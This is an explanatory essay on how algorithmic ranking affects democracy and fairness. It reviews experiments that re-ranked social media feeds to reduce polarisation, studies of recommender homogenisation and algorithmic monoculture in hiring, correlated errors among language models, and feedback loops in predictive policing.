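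How much justification a media company's choice of democratic model needs depends partly on how easily readers can go elsewhere. Leaving the choice to the company seems reasonable for one newspaper among many, but less so for a platform that most of a country uses. Vrijenhoek and colleagues add that any system that promotes some voices over others should have public criteria and methods and be open to audits. If a newspaper publishes a target of equal space for each party, readers can at least dispute the target and check whether the paper meets it.

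## What happened when social media feeds were re-ranked for social goals?

A feed can give both parties equal space and still consist of each side's attacks on the other. Bridging-based ranking tries to avoid this by favouring posts valued by people who usually disagree with each other. X's Community Notes, which attaches users' corrections to misleading posts, relies on this idea, and Meta has used it to help rank comments.

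Suppose a model predicts, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable two posts would be to the average Democrat and the average Republican. Post A gets 5 and 2, and post B gets 3 and 3. A ranking that adds the scores puts A first, by 7 to 6. A bridging ranking can use the lower score of each pair, which puts B first, by 3 to 2. A high score from one side then can't make up for a low score from the other. The drawback is that a post about an injustice that only one party takes seriously will rank low even if that party is right.

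### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 US presidential election. Three came from a competition judged by academics, and the team chose the other two.

The Diverse Approval ranker uses the lower-score method. It replaces political posts in a user's feed with posts that the language model GPT-4o-mini rates at least 3 for both parties. These ratings are the model's estimates of what Democrats and Republicans would approve of, and the team did not systematically validate them.

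Uprank Bridging considers how a post is written. It reorders posts and comments by their average score for six qualities, including reasoning, compassion and curiosity, which classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit detect. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also subtracts points for undesirable qualities:

score = bridging − ½ persuasion − ½ toxicity

Persuasion covers qualities such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and toxicity covers qualities such as insults and threats. For example, a moving but angry post might score 0.5 for bridging, 0.6 for persuasion and 0.2 for toxicity, giving a total of 0.1. A bland post that scored 0.3 for bridging and zero for the other two would rank above it, although Uprank Bridging alone would put the angry post first. The classifiers are proxies too, and the team dropped a seventh quality, nuance, after finding that its classifier mostly detected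 comment length.

The other two rankers bring in new posts. Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of a feed with posts that contradict party stereotypes, such as one showing a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician. Add News inserts posts on topics the user already sees, drawn from 95 reliable news outlets of varied political leanings, without removing anything.

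All five rankers worked through a browser extension. When a participant opened a feed, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which returned an altered list. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so that delays would not reveal which group a participant was in. The extension assigned two-sevenths of participants to the control group and one-seventh to each ranker.

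Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 completed the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week. The team surveyed participants again just before the election and just before the inauguration in January 2025, when 3,739 responded. Dropout was similar in all groups, so it probably didn't bias the comparison between them.

The experiment ran for six months, but people had used the new rankings for about three to four months by the last survey, in January. The two Uprank rankers started in early September and the other three in October. The survey estimates also include answers from just before the election, when the three later rankers had been changing Facebook feeds for only one or two weeks.

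### Less polarisation, but a slightly worse experience

The main target was affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The index combined people's ratings of each party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) with their answers about how comfortable they were having friends from each party.

Across all five rankers, the combined index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which was significant at the usual 5% level. The gap between the two thermometer ratings shrank by about 1.5 points, from an average of about 40. The gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so Stray and colleagues equate the change to reversing two and a half years of polarisation. More than 95% of the gap remained, however, and the change in it was significant only at the 10% level.

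The next table shows the results for each ranker compared with the control group. The two indexes are in standard deviations, time is in minutes a day, and a dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarisation | User experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
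| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Reported for all rankers | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

The rankers "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" produced the only significant reductions in polarisation. "Diverse Approval", the most literal form of bridging-based ranking, had the smallest estimated effect. This is disappointing for bridging-based ranking, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that any one ranker works better than another.

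The user-experience index was based on people's reports of whether they had recently made meaningful connections or learned something useful on each platform, and whether they had seen things that upset them or seemed bad for the world. It fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of two rankers, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The researchers suggest that people find negative news and challenges to their beliefs unpleasant, and that the rankers may have replaced political posts people valued. Add News removed no posts, so the last explanation can't apply to it. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post announcing the results, adds that the rankers never went through user testing. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic is the most promising of the five because it reduced polarisation without significantly worsening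 user experience.

### Did people spend less time on the platforms?

The reported changes in time were small in absolute terms because participants spent only a few minutes a day on each site in a desktop browser. Time spent fell by about 7% on Facebook and about 11% on Reddit, and rose by about 11% on X. The researchers don't know why X differed. They conclude that platforms don't always have to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business.

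However, the figures for time "across all rankers" seem to cover only two of them. They are almost identical to the supplement's separate results for the two Uprank rankers, on every platform and for a second measure of engagement. The statistical model is probably the reason. It compares people who enrolled on the same day and have the same start date, and it assigns the control group the start dates of the Uprank rankers. This leaves almost nobody in the control group to compare with the three rankers that started in October. Diverse Approval, which cut time on X by half a minute a day, would then hardly affect the reported total. A plain average of the five estimates for X is about +0.13 minutes, less than half the published figure.

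Before the rankers started, the team also recorded in a public registry (Beknazar-Yuzbashev 2024, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*) that it would judge active time by the total for all three platforms, with separate platform results as an additional analysis. That total fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 11 seconds, which is significant only at the 10% level. The title's claim that polarisation fell "without sacrificing engagement" is therefore reasonable for the three platforms together, but it describes the Facebook result poorly.

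### Six outcomes that did not change

The registry lists ten primary outcomes. Six showed no significant change across the rankers:

- mental health
- support for partisan violence
- beliefs about the other party's support for violence
- empathy with the other party
- political knowledge
- negative emotions while reading a feed

The other four outcomes were polarisation, social media use, and two measures of experience that the team merged into one index. Even Add News, which was meant to inform people, did not improve their knowledge of the news. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, did rise slightly.

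Testing many outcomes makes it more likely that at least one will appear significant by chance. If the true effect on each of ten independent outcomes were zero, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one being significant at the 5% level. The simplest correction divides that threshold by ten, to 0.5%. The reported estimates imply a p-value of roughly 2% for polarisation, which is above the stricter threshold, and about 0.2% for the worse user experience, which is below it. The evidence that the rankers made feeds less pleasant is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarisation.

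This correction is severe, and the team didn't pick out polarisation after seeing the results, since four of the five rankers were designed to reduce it. All five estimates are negative, though they aren't independent because they share a control group. The result is plausible but needs replication.

The sample also limits how widely the findings apply. The team screened over 250,000 people to find desktop users who would install the extension for a small payment, and 62% of the final sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Polarisation fell by about the same amount among Democrats and others, so the political imbalance may not matter much for that result. It matters more for user experience, which declined mainly among Democrats. Among people who hadn't used X before the rankers started, polarisation fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which was not significant. X may therefore account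 for much of the effect, although the difference could also be due to chance.

The rankers couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media, so a platform that adopted them might have a larger effect. Stray and colleagues also expect less polarised users to share less polarising posts, and politicians and journalists to adapt to the new incentives. Both are possible, but adaptation can also weaken a ranking. For example, parties that wrote harsher posts to suit Facebook's formula could learn to add a touching personal story to an attack.

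### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

In an earlier experiment that tested a narrower change, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 people in the summer before the election. They reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which appeared in *Science* in 2025. The experiment built on *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), which turned social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into a ranking objective.

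A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile and made up about 11% of what participants normally saw. After three days of normal use, one experiment pushed these posts far down the feed for a week, while a parallel experiment inserted extra ones. Each experiment had its own control group.

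People felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer when their feeds had fewer hostile posts, and 2.48 degrees colder when their feeds had more. The 95% confidence intervals only just exclude zero (0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17), but two separate experiments with opposite effects are more convincing than one. In surveys within the feed, people also reported less anger and sadness when hostile posts were reduced, and more of both when they were increased. These emotional effects had disappeared when people were surveyed the day after the experiment. Engagement did not change significantly in either experiment.

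Stray and colleagues compare this effect of 2.1 points with their own 1.5 and suggest that the findings may be replicable. But Piccardi and colleagues measured how warmly people felt towards the other party, while Stray and colleagues measured the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. That gap can also shrink because people like their own party less. Stray and colleagues' estimates suggest that people warmed to the other party and cooled towards their own by about the same amount, though neither change was significant alone. Someone who wants people to think better of their opponents might count only about half of the 1.5 points as progress.

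### Turning the whole algorithm on or off

In other experiments, during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the entire ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a newest-first feed. The change lowered engagement and substantially altered the political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshared posts from Facebook, or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, didn't reduce polarisation either.

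Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching in both directions between X's ranked feed and its newest-first feed. In summer 2023 they paid 4,965 US users to stay on one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before. Among people who had been using the newest-first feed, switching to the ranked feed moved opinions in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of views on policy and current events. People who switched from the ranked feed to the newest-first feed showed no comparable change.

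The accounts people follow help to explain this difference. X's algorithm promoted conservative content, and users who saw it began to follow conservative activists. They kept following them after the algorithm was turned off, so their newest-first feeds still included the activists' posts. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off, as the one with Meta did, can therefore find no effect even if the algorithm had already changed people's views. The minority of users who had chosen newest-first order may also react differently from those who had kept the default.

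Affective polarisation didn't change significantly in either direction. In its summary of the research, the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues change faster than deeper political identities, which may take more than a few weeks to shift.

| Experiment | What changed | Comparison | Length | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | Newest-first order | Ranked Facebook and Instagram feeds | Around the election | No detectable effect |
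| Gauthier and colleagues | Whole algorithm on or off | The feed people had used before | 7 weeks | No significant effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved up or down | Normal X feed | 7 days | About 2 degrees in each direction |
| Stray and colleagues | Five rankers | Normal feeds on three sites | 3 to 4 months before the last survey | Gap down by 1.5 points |

The experiments that targeted particular content found effects on polarisation, while those that changed the whole feed did not. The scope of the change is a plausible reason for the different results. Newest-first order removes some of the angriest posts but also the ranking's quality filters, and the two changes could cancel out. Duration can't be the whole explanation, since the shortest experiment found the largest effect on feelings about the other party.

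The comparison feeds also differed. Facebook had already reduced the boost for some widely reshared political posts in spring 2020, which may have left less for researchers to improve. X's feed in 2024 used a different algorithm from Facebook's.

The results may also conflict less than they seem to. The five rankers' effect of 0.027 standard deviations is too small for most experiments to detect. For example, among people who turned X's algorithm off, the 95% interval for the effect on engagement ran from −0.12 to 0.01. If the estimates for polarisation were similarly precise, an effect that small could easily have gone unnoticed.

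### Could a platform do this to everyone?

Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge agreed to "small changes to which content you see on social media", but did not know which ranker they had, if any. Researchers have good reason to withhold this information, since people who know that an experiment is meant to make them less hostile may give the answers they think the researchers want. A platform that changed everyone's feed would not have this reason, or the consent that the participants gave.

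Most users probably wouldn't notice that their feed had been re-ranked. In the experiment with hostile posts, 74% of participants said the extension had made no difference to their time on X. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of a popular Reddit feed with the same posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that someone would choose to read it by about 40%, yet people rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices. A ranking that warms people's feelings towards their opponents without their noticing is a clear candidate for manipulation, if manipulation is defined as hidden influence.

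Engagement ranking is just as hard for users to notice as prosocial ranking, and they didn't meaningfully agree to it either. The experiment on X's algorithm shows that a platform's existing ranking can also affect its users' politics. But prosocial ranking is harder to defend in one respect, because its designers intend to change how people feel about politics, whereas engagement ranking may do so as a side effect. If manipulation means deliberately changing someone's preferences without permission, prosocial ranking fits the definition more closely, despite its designers' better intentions.

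Stray and colleagues reply that they want to make destructive conflict constructive, so that opponents can disagree without hatred or violence, rather than eliminate conflict or enforce consensus. They therefore measured hostility, empathy and support for violence, and did not count movement towards a particular policy as success.

The reply answers the charge that the rankers promote one party's programme, at least with respect to their purpose. The evidence for constructive conflict is weaker, because empathy and support for violence didn't change. The ten primary outcomes also didn't include people's policy views, and X's algorithm shifted such views without changing affective polarisation. A ranker could therefore change opinions without changing the measures chosen for constructive conflict. A platform relying on this defence would have to measure opinions as well.

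People also disagree about whether constructive conflict is the right ideal. A ranking that penalises moral outrage may quieten someone who is outraged for good reason, and people who favour the critical model of democracy would want unheard voices to be expressed in an emotional tone. The researchers' reply also does not solve the problem of consent, because people can object to a secret attempt to improve their attitudes even if they would welcome the improvement.

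A platform could meet much of this objection by announcing the goal, publishing the criteria and letting people switch the ranking off permanently. Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, which would let users of Bluesky and related apps choose such feeds. Letting people choose respects autonomy better than a secret change, but those who pick a feed designed to reduce hostility may be the ones who need it least. A default would reach far more people, and a platform could justify it by its effect on others, as with election news.

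Outside scrutiny would matter even if the default were published and its purpose were good. Piccardi and colleagues made people colder towards the other party by showing each person only about 11 extra hostile posts a day. A company that can lower hostility by changing a ranking can raise it the same way, and its users would be no more likely to notice.

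## Does relying on the same predictions make decisions and people more alike?

When one company changes how it ranks millions of people's feeds, it pushes them all in the same direction. People who share a recommender may come to read, watch and buy the same things. Employers who share a screening tool may all make the same mistake about the same applicant. Similar taste in music is mostly harmless, but a repeated mistake can keep someone out of work, so the two effects need separate evidence.

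### More variety for each person, less for everyone

A recommender can widen the range of things each user tries while narrowing the range users consume as a group. Suppose four listeners each play three songs a day by one favourite artist. Then a music service starts recommending artists A and B to all of them.

| Listener | Artists played before | Artists played after | Number of different artists |
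|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A, A, A | A, A, B | 1, then 2 |
| Ben | B, B, B | A, B, B | 1, then 2 |
| Cleo | C, C, C | A, B, C | 1, then 3 |
| Dev | D, D, D | A, B, D | 1, then 3 |

Everyone hears more artists than before, but A and B's share of all plays rises from half to five-sixths. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every artist gets equal plays and approaches 1 when one artist gets them all, rises from 0 to 0.33. A service that measured only the variety in each person's list would count this as a success.

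*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) uses a mathematical model and simulations to show that recommender systems can make shoppers' purchases more alike. Many recommenders rely on past sales, so they can't recommend a product that few people have bought. They lead each shopper to new products, but often lead different shoppers to the same ones. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2019) reports a randomised experiment on a large North American retailer's website. Recommendations based on what other customers had bought or viewed made sales less diverse overall. Niche products sold more, but popular products gained more than niche ones.

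### A recommender that learns from its own effects

Retraining can strengthen this tendency, because the log records choices that the recommender helped to cause. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with 100 users and ten new items at every step. Each user multiplies how much she expects to like an item by n^(−0.8), where n is the item's place in the list, and picks the item with the highest result. She chooses the tenth item over the first only if she expects to like it more than 6.3 times as much. If the platform ignores the effect of position, it mistakes some of the ranking's influence for her taste.

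The researchers compared systems trained once with systems retrained at every step. To measure how alike two users were, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. If two people each chose ten items and had five in common, their similarity was 5/15, or 0.33. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should like similar things, so the researchers used as their baseline an ideal recommender that knew how much each user would enjoy each item.

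When the systems were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than the ideal and then returned to it. With repeated training, every system except random recommendation made users more alike than the ideal, without a matching gain in enjoyment. Ranking by popularity increased similarity the most across the whole population. Users who got less enjoyment also tended to be more like their nearest neighbours. This correlation doesn't prove that similarity caused the loss, but a model fitted to the majority would plausibly serve unusual users worst.

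The simulated users' tastes never changed, so only their behaviour converged. Their enjoyment also didn't depend on variety, and Chaney and colleagues expect the harm would be larger if it did. In a preliminary test, they reweighted the logged choices to correct for the recommender's influence, which raised enjoyment and reduced similarity. A platform can only make such corrections if it records what it showed people as well as what they chose.

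### The same mistake at every employer

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or closely similar algorithms. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a good applicant with probability 0.1. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five reject her is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If they share one algorithm, the probability is 0.1. Among 100,000 good applicants, all five employers would reject one on average if their errors were independent, and 10,000 if they shared an algorithm.

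Good applicants face an average of half a wrongful rejection each, whether the errors are independent or come from a shared algorithm. With independent errors, about 41% of them are wrongly rejected at least once, but nearly all of those are accepted somewhere else. With a shared algorithm, 90% are never wrongly rejected, and the other 10% are rejected all five times.

However, a candidate who gets through a screen may still not get a job. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs and candidates is fixed, the same number of people end up jobless however many algorithms the employers use. For instance, with three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one in three chance of missing out whether the employers share an algorithm or use separate ones. With separate algorithms, even a candidate whom every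 firm ranks second can miss out if each firm ranks a different person first.

Their argument refutes the claim that monoculture must leave more people without work. It doesn't answer the complaint of the good applicant in the example, who loses a job to somebody less suitable because of one error. Her complaint is about accuracy, which Hedden and Raghavan consider a better objection to monoculture. They discuss a model by Peng and Garg in which each firm has its own equally accurate algorithm with independent errors. As the number of firms grows, the probability that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 1, because at least one algorithm will almost certainly rate a strong candidate highly.

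### When a better algorithm leads to worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that employers who share an algorithm, and so repeat its errors, can make worse hires on average than if they had used their own recruiters, even when the algorithm is more accurate. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiters, whose ranking is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The second firm hires the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

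The proof relies on two conditions. First, suppose that two independent and equally accurate rankings, π and σ, disagree about who is best. The first candidate on a list must then be better, on average, than the second candidate on the same list:

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

This makes a separate list useful, because a firm that hires second can often still get its first choice if it has its own list, but has to take its second choice if it shares its rival's. The other condition is that the firm hiring second does better, on average, when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

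If both conditions hold, then for any level of recruiter accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by adopting, whatever the other firm does. But if both adopt it, they hire worse people than if both had kept their recruiters.

For example, suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings, a ranking becomes less likely by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. If the factor is 2 for the recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm, the recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The average value of a firm's hire is then as follows.

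| The firm uses | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiters | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| The algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get 1.239 each, when they could have had 1.241. The loss is tiny, and it occurs only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival had adopted the algorithm would do better to keep its recruiters, and above it, both firms gain by sharing the algorithm.

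Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example with a loss of about 4%. Their conditions always hold in the Mallows model, and for three candidates they also hold when errors in the candidates' scores follow a bell curve. But in Plackett-Luce, another common model, sharing a ranking does no harm of this kind. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The theorem shows that greater accuracy at each firm doesn't guarantee better hiring overall, but the damage may often be small.

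### An audit of one vendor's decisions

In practice, employers rarely use identical screening tools, but their tools can share a vendor, data and tests. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained four years of records from pymetrics, covering about 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers. The company has job applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as planning and appetite for risk. It used 555 models for 1,746 positions, so many positions shared a model. It also reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone for most of a year.

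Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied for ten. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If rejections had been independent across positions at that rate, about 3% of people would have been rejected from all four and 0.02% from all ten. These estimates are rough because rejection rates differ between positions, but the researchers also found significantly more people rejected everywhere than independence would produce when they accounted for those differences.

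They contrast this with an earlier study in which economists sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US firms, and rejections across firms almost exactly matched the rate expected if each firm decided independently. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their CVs to be about equally appealing apart from the traits they were testing, so the firms had few real differences in quality to agree about. Real applicants do differ in quality, so even employers with nothing in common would probably reject some of the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they couldn't tell how many of the repeated rejections were errors.

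When pymetrics scored 939 sampled applicants with 495 models, even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52, so it seems that no one in the data would have been rejected by every model. But people can't apply everywhere. In a simulation where applicants chose among positions connected to those they had actually applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

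The audit also found that errors may fall on the same groups. Under US guidelines, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is significantly lower than the rate for the most successful group and less than 80% of it. Across all applications, Black applicants' rate was 90% of White applicants' rate. When the researchers checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. An auditor who pools data from a vendor's clients can therefore miss discrimination at particular employers.

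### Language models that make the same mistakes

Buying tools from different vendors would help less if the vendors' models made the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a separate set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer errors, but a person misjudged by one would be more likely to be misjudged by others too.

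The researchers then simulated employers who used language models to rank real CVs for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the employers had ranked people at random, only 0.3% would have got no interview. But if every employer had ranked people perfectly, they would all have picked the same quarter and excluded the other 75%. So a high exclusion rate can come from shared errors or from shared good judgement, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

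In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten language models to choose between pairs of invented applicants for 76 occupations, varying the names and graduation dates to suggest different races, sexes and ages. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. If each model's preference were a coin toss, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. The actual share was 5.6% with "base" models, which have only learned to predict text, and 17.3% after post-training, the further training that turns them into assistants.

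Most of the increase seems to come from agreement about qualifications, which mattered more to the models' choices after post-training. But eight of the ten also became less favourable to older applicants. After post-training, they excluded 20.1% of the older group and 14.5% of the younger one. The models were small enough to run on a single chip and were given short profiles, not full CVs, so the results may not apply to the systems employers use.

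Shared models could also make people's writing more alike. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that different language models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than different people's answers did. Someone who switches to another assistant for a new idea may therefore get a very similar one.

### Lotteries, varied models and exceptions

Adding some chance to each decision can stop an error from repeating. Suppose each of the five employers with a shared algorithm also interviews one in five of the applicants the algorithm rejects, chosen by lottery. A good applicant whom the algorithm misjudges then misses all five interviews with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. This lowers a good applicant's overall risk of exclusion from 10% to about 3.3%. However, many of the extra interviews go to people the algorithm correctly rejected.

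The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who worked on the pymetrics audit, defends this kind of randomisation. She argues that people whom a system shuts out everywhere could reasonably reject it if an alternative with little downside would reduce exclusion rather than shift it to others. One objection is that a lottery can treat two identical applicants differently without giving either a reason, and can pass over a stronger applicant for a weaker one.

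The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness can require a lottery even when claims are unequal, with better odds for people with stronger claims. Hedden and Raghavan doubt this, and add that the wrong lottery could be less fair than none. If two candidates ought to have chances of 0.9 and 0.1, giving the job to the stronger one is closer to that ideal than tossing a coin. Randomisation is easiest to defend near the cut-off, where the scores are too imprecise to show who is better. A fixed threshold is also arbitrary there, and employers who share one all repeat the same arbitrary choice.

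Employers could use different models, but the evidence on language models suggests that choosing different brands isn't enough. Bone and colleagues recommend that firms use their own post-training data, and that regulators measure how closely different firms' biases match. Firms may not diversify without outside pressure, since in the table above each one gains by adopting the shared algorithm. Another option is to average many algorithms' scores into one. This can be at least as accurate as using them separately, but Hedden and Raghavan aren't sure it is practical, and every employer using the average would still misjudge the same people.

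*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2023) proposes a different protection, under which a decision-maker shouldn't presume that an accurate rule suits the person in front of them, and should check more carefully when the possible harm is greater. Such a right requires a way to find the exceptions. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) groups cases that no available model can usefully tell apart, then tests whether an expert's opinion predicts the outcome within each group. In a test on chest X-rays, doctors were no better than the algorithms on average, but their judgement could improve predictions for nearly 30% of patients. The doctors' judgement added information even where several models agreed, so agreement between models is a poor reason to skip human review.

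A doctor can know things about a patient that an X-ray doesn't show, but a recruiter who reads the same CV as the algorithm may add only personal bias. A right to human review is therefore most useful when the reviewer can look at evidence the algorithm didn't have, such as a work sample or an explanation for a gap in employment.

### When uniformity is better

Some sameness is useful. In a deliberative democracy, citizens need some news in common, so a recommender that gave every reader different topics would also do harm. In hiring, separate systems favour people who can make many applications, because each one is another chance. A single algorithm removes that advantage, and it can make discrimination easier to find and correct than across dozens of separate systems.

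The case for uniformity is strongest where people are entitled to the same treatment on the same facts. Two families with the same income and rent should get the same housing benefit. If one gets less, the possibility that another office would have decided differently doesn't make up for it. Hiring involves more uncertainty about who is best, and a second opinion can reveal merit that the first one missed. Even with a uniform rule, a benefits office can work from an incorrect record, so claimants need to be able to appeal to someone who can correct it.

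## When may a prediction about a person be used to prevent harm?

A mistaken prediction is harder to put right than a mistaken record, because an institution that steps in early may never find out what would have happened otherwise. A benefits office that finds a mistake in a claimant's record can correct it and pay the arrears.

Such mistakes are common when the harm is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people will cause some serious harm, and that a tool finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It flags 80 people who would cause the harm and 990 who wouldn't, so only 7.5% of the 1,070 flagged people would have caused it. In general, let b be the share of people who will cause the harm (the base rate), s the share of them that the tool finds, and f the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags. Then

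share of flags that are correct = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

This tool classifies 89.9% of the 10,000 people correctly, but a tool that flagged nobody would classify 99% correctly. For half the flags to be correct, f would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8%.

Whether 7.5% is good enough depends on the response. Suppose the police detain all 1,070 people for 30 days, and this prevents all 80 harms. The other 990 people spend a total of 29,700 days in detention, which is about a year for each harm prevented. Now suppose a charity offers all 1,070 a support worker instead, and this prevents 20 of the 80 harms, or one for every 54 offers. The same number of offers to people chosen at random would prevent about three. Anyone who doesn't need a support worker can say no, so a tool can be accurate enough to justify offering help even if it isn't accurate enough to justify detention. But if refusing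 the offer counts against people, false alarms again harm those wrongly flagged.

An institution that acts on a prediction relies on three separate claims: that the prediction is accurate, that the intervention works, and that the institution is justified in treating the person this way. In the detention example, we assumed that the intervention works perfectly, but many people would still say that the police are not justified in locking up 990 people who were never going to hurt anyone.

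### Policing and the courts

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. The officers then add the crimes they find to the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with one officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn. The urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in neighbourhood A and a black ball for each one in neighbourhood B. Every day someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes in. Nobody records crime in the other neighbourhood that day.

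If n is the number of balls of a colour and λ is the chance that a visit uncovers a crime, the chance that the next new ball is red is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

The new data therefore depend on both crime and where the officer already goes. Suppose crime is equally common in both places, but past policing has left 60 red balls and 40 black ones. On average, 60% of new balls will be red, which seems to confirm the old records. The long-run share of red balls is random, with an average of 60%, and does not tend towards the correct 50%.

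Even a small difference in crime rates eventually concentrates all patrols in one area. If a visit uncovers crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, the officer ends up going only to B, whereas dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send the officer there 52% of the time.

Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop between patrols and recorded crime, because residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in two Oakland districts using estimates of drug use, under which the district with more drug use should get 56.7% of patrols. When the simulation recorded only crimes that officers discovered, it sent every patrol to that district. If reports and discoveries count equally, their formula gives it about 60%. The runaway effect is therefore probably a greater danger for drug offences, which officers mostly discover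 themselves, than for burglaries, which victims report.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If officers spend 90% of their time in area A and 10% in area B, the department should discard 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those in B. The remaining records then reflect the crime rates. In simulations, this brought PredPol, a commercial system, close to the correct shares, though its predictions stayed noisy. The correction assumes that officers and residents discover and report crime at its true rate everywhere. They acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting is uneven, in which case the correction might fail.

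Even a perfectly accurate crime map wouldn't show that extra patrols prevent crime. *Algorithms and values in justice and security* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2020) cites falls of 19–20% in property crime in two California police districts while algorithms were in use. Crime can fall for many other reasons, so this is weak evidence that the algorithms helped.

Chicago's police scored people as well as places, using a Strategic Subject List to estimate who was likely to be involved in gun violence, as perpetrator or victim. According to research that Hayes and colleagues cite, people on the list were 233 times as likely as the average resident to become homicide victims, yet only 0.7% of them became victims in the year studied. An outreach worker could make good use of that information, but a patrol officer who recognises a name from the list may become suspicious and afraid, even though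 the person may be more likely to need protection.

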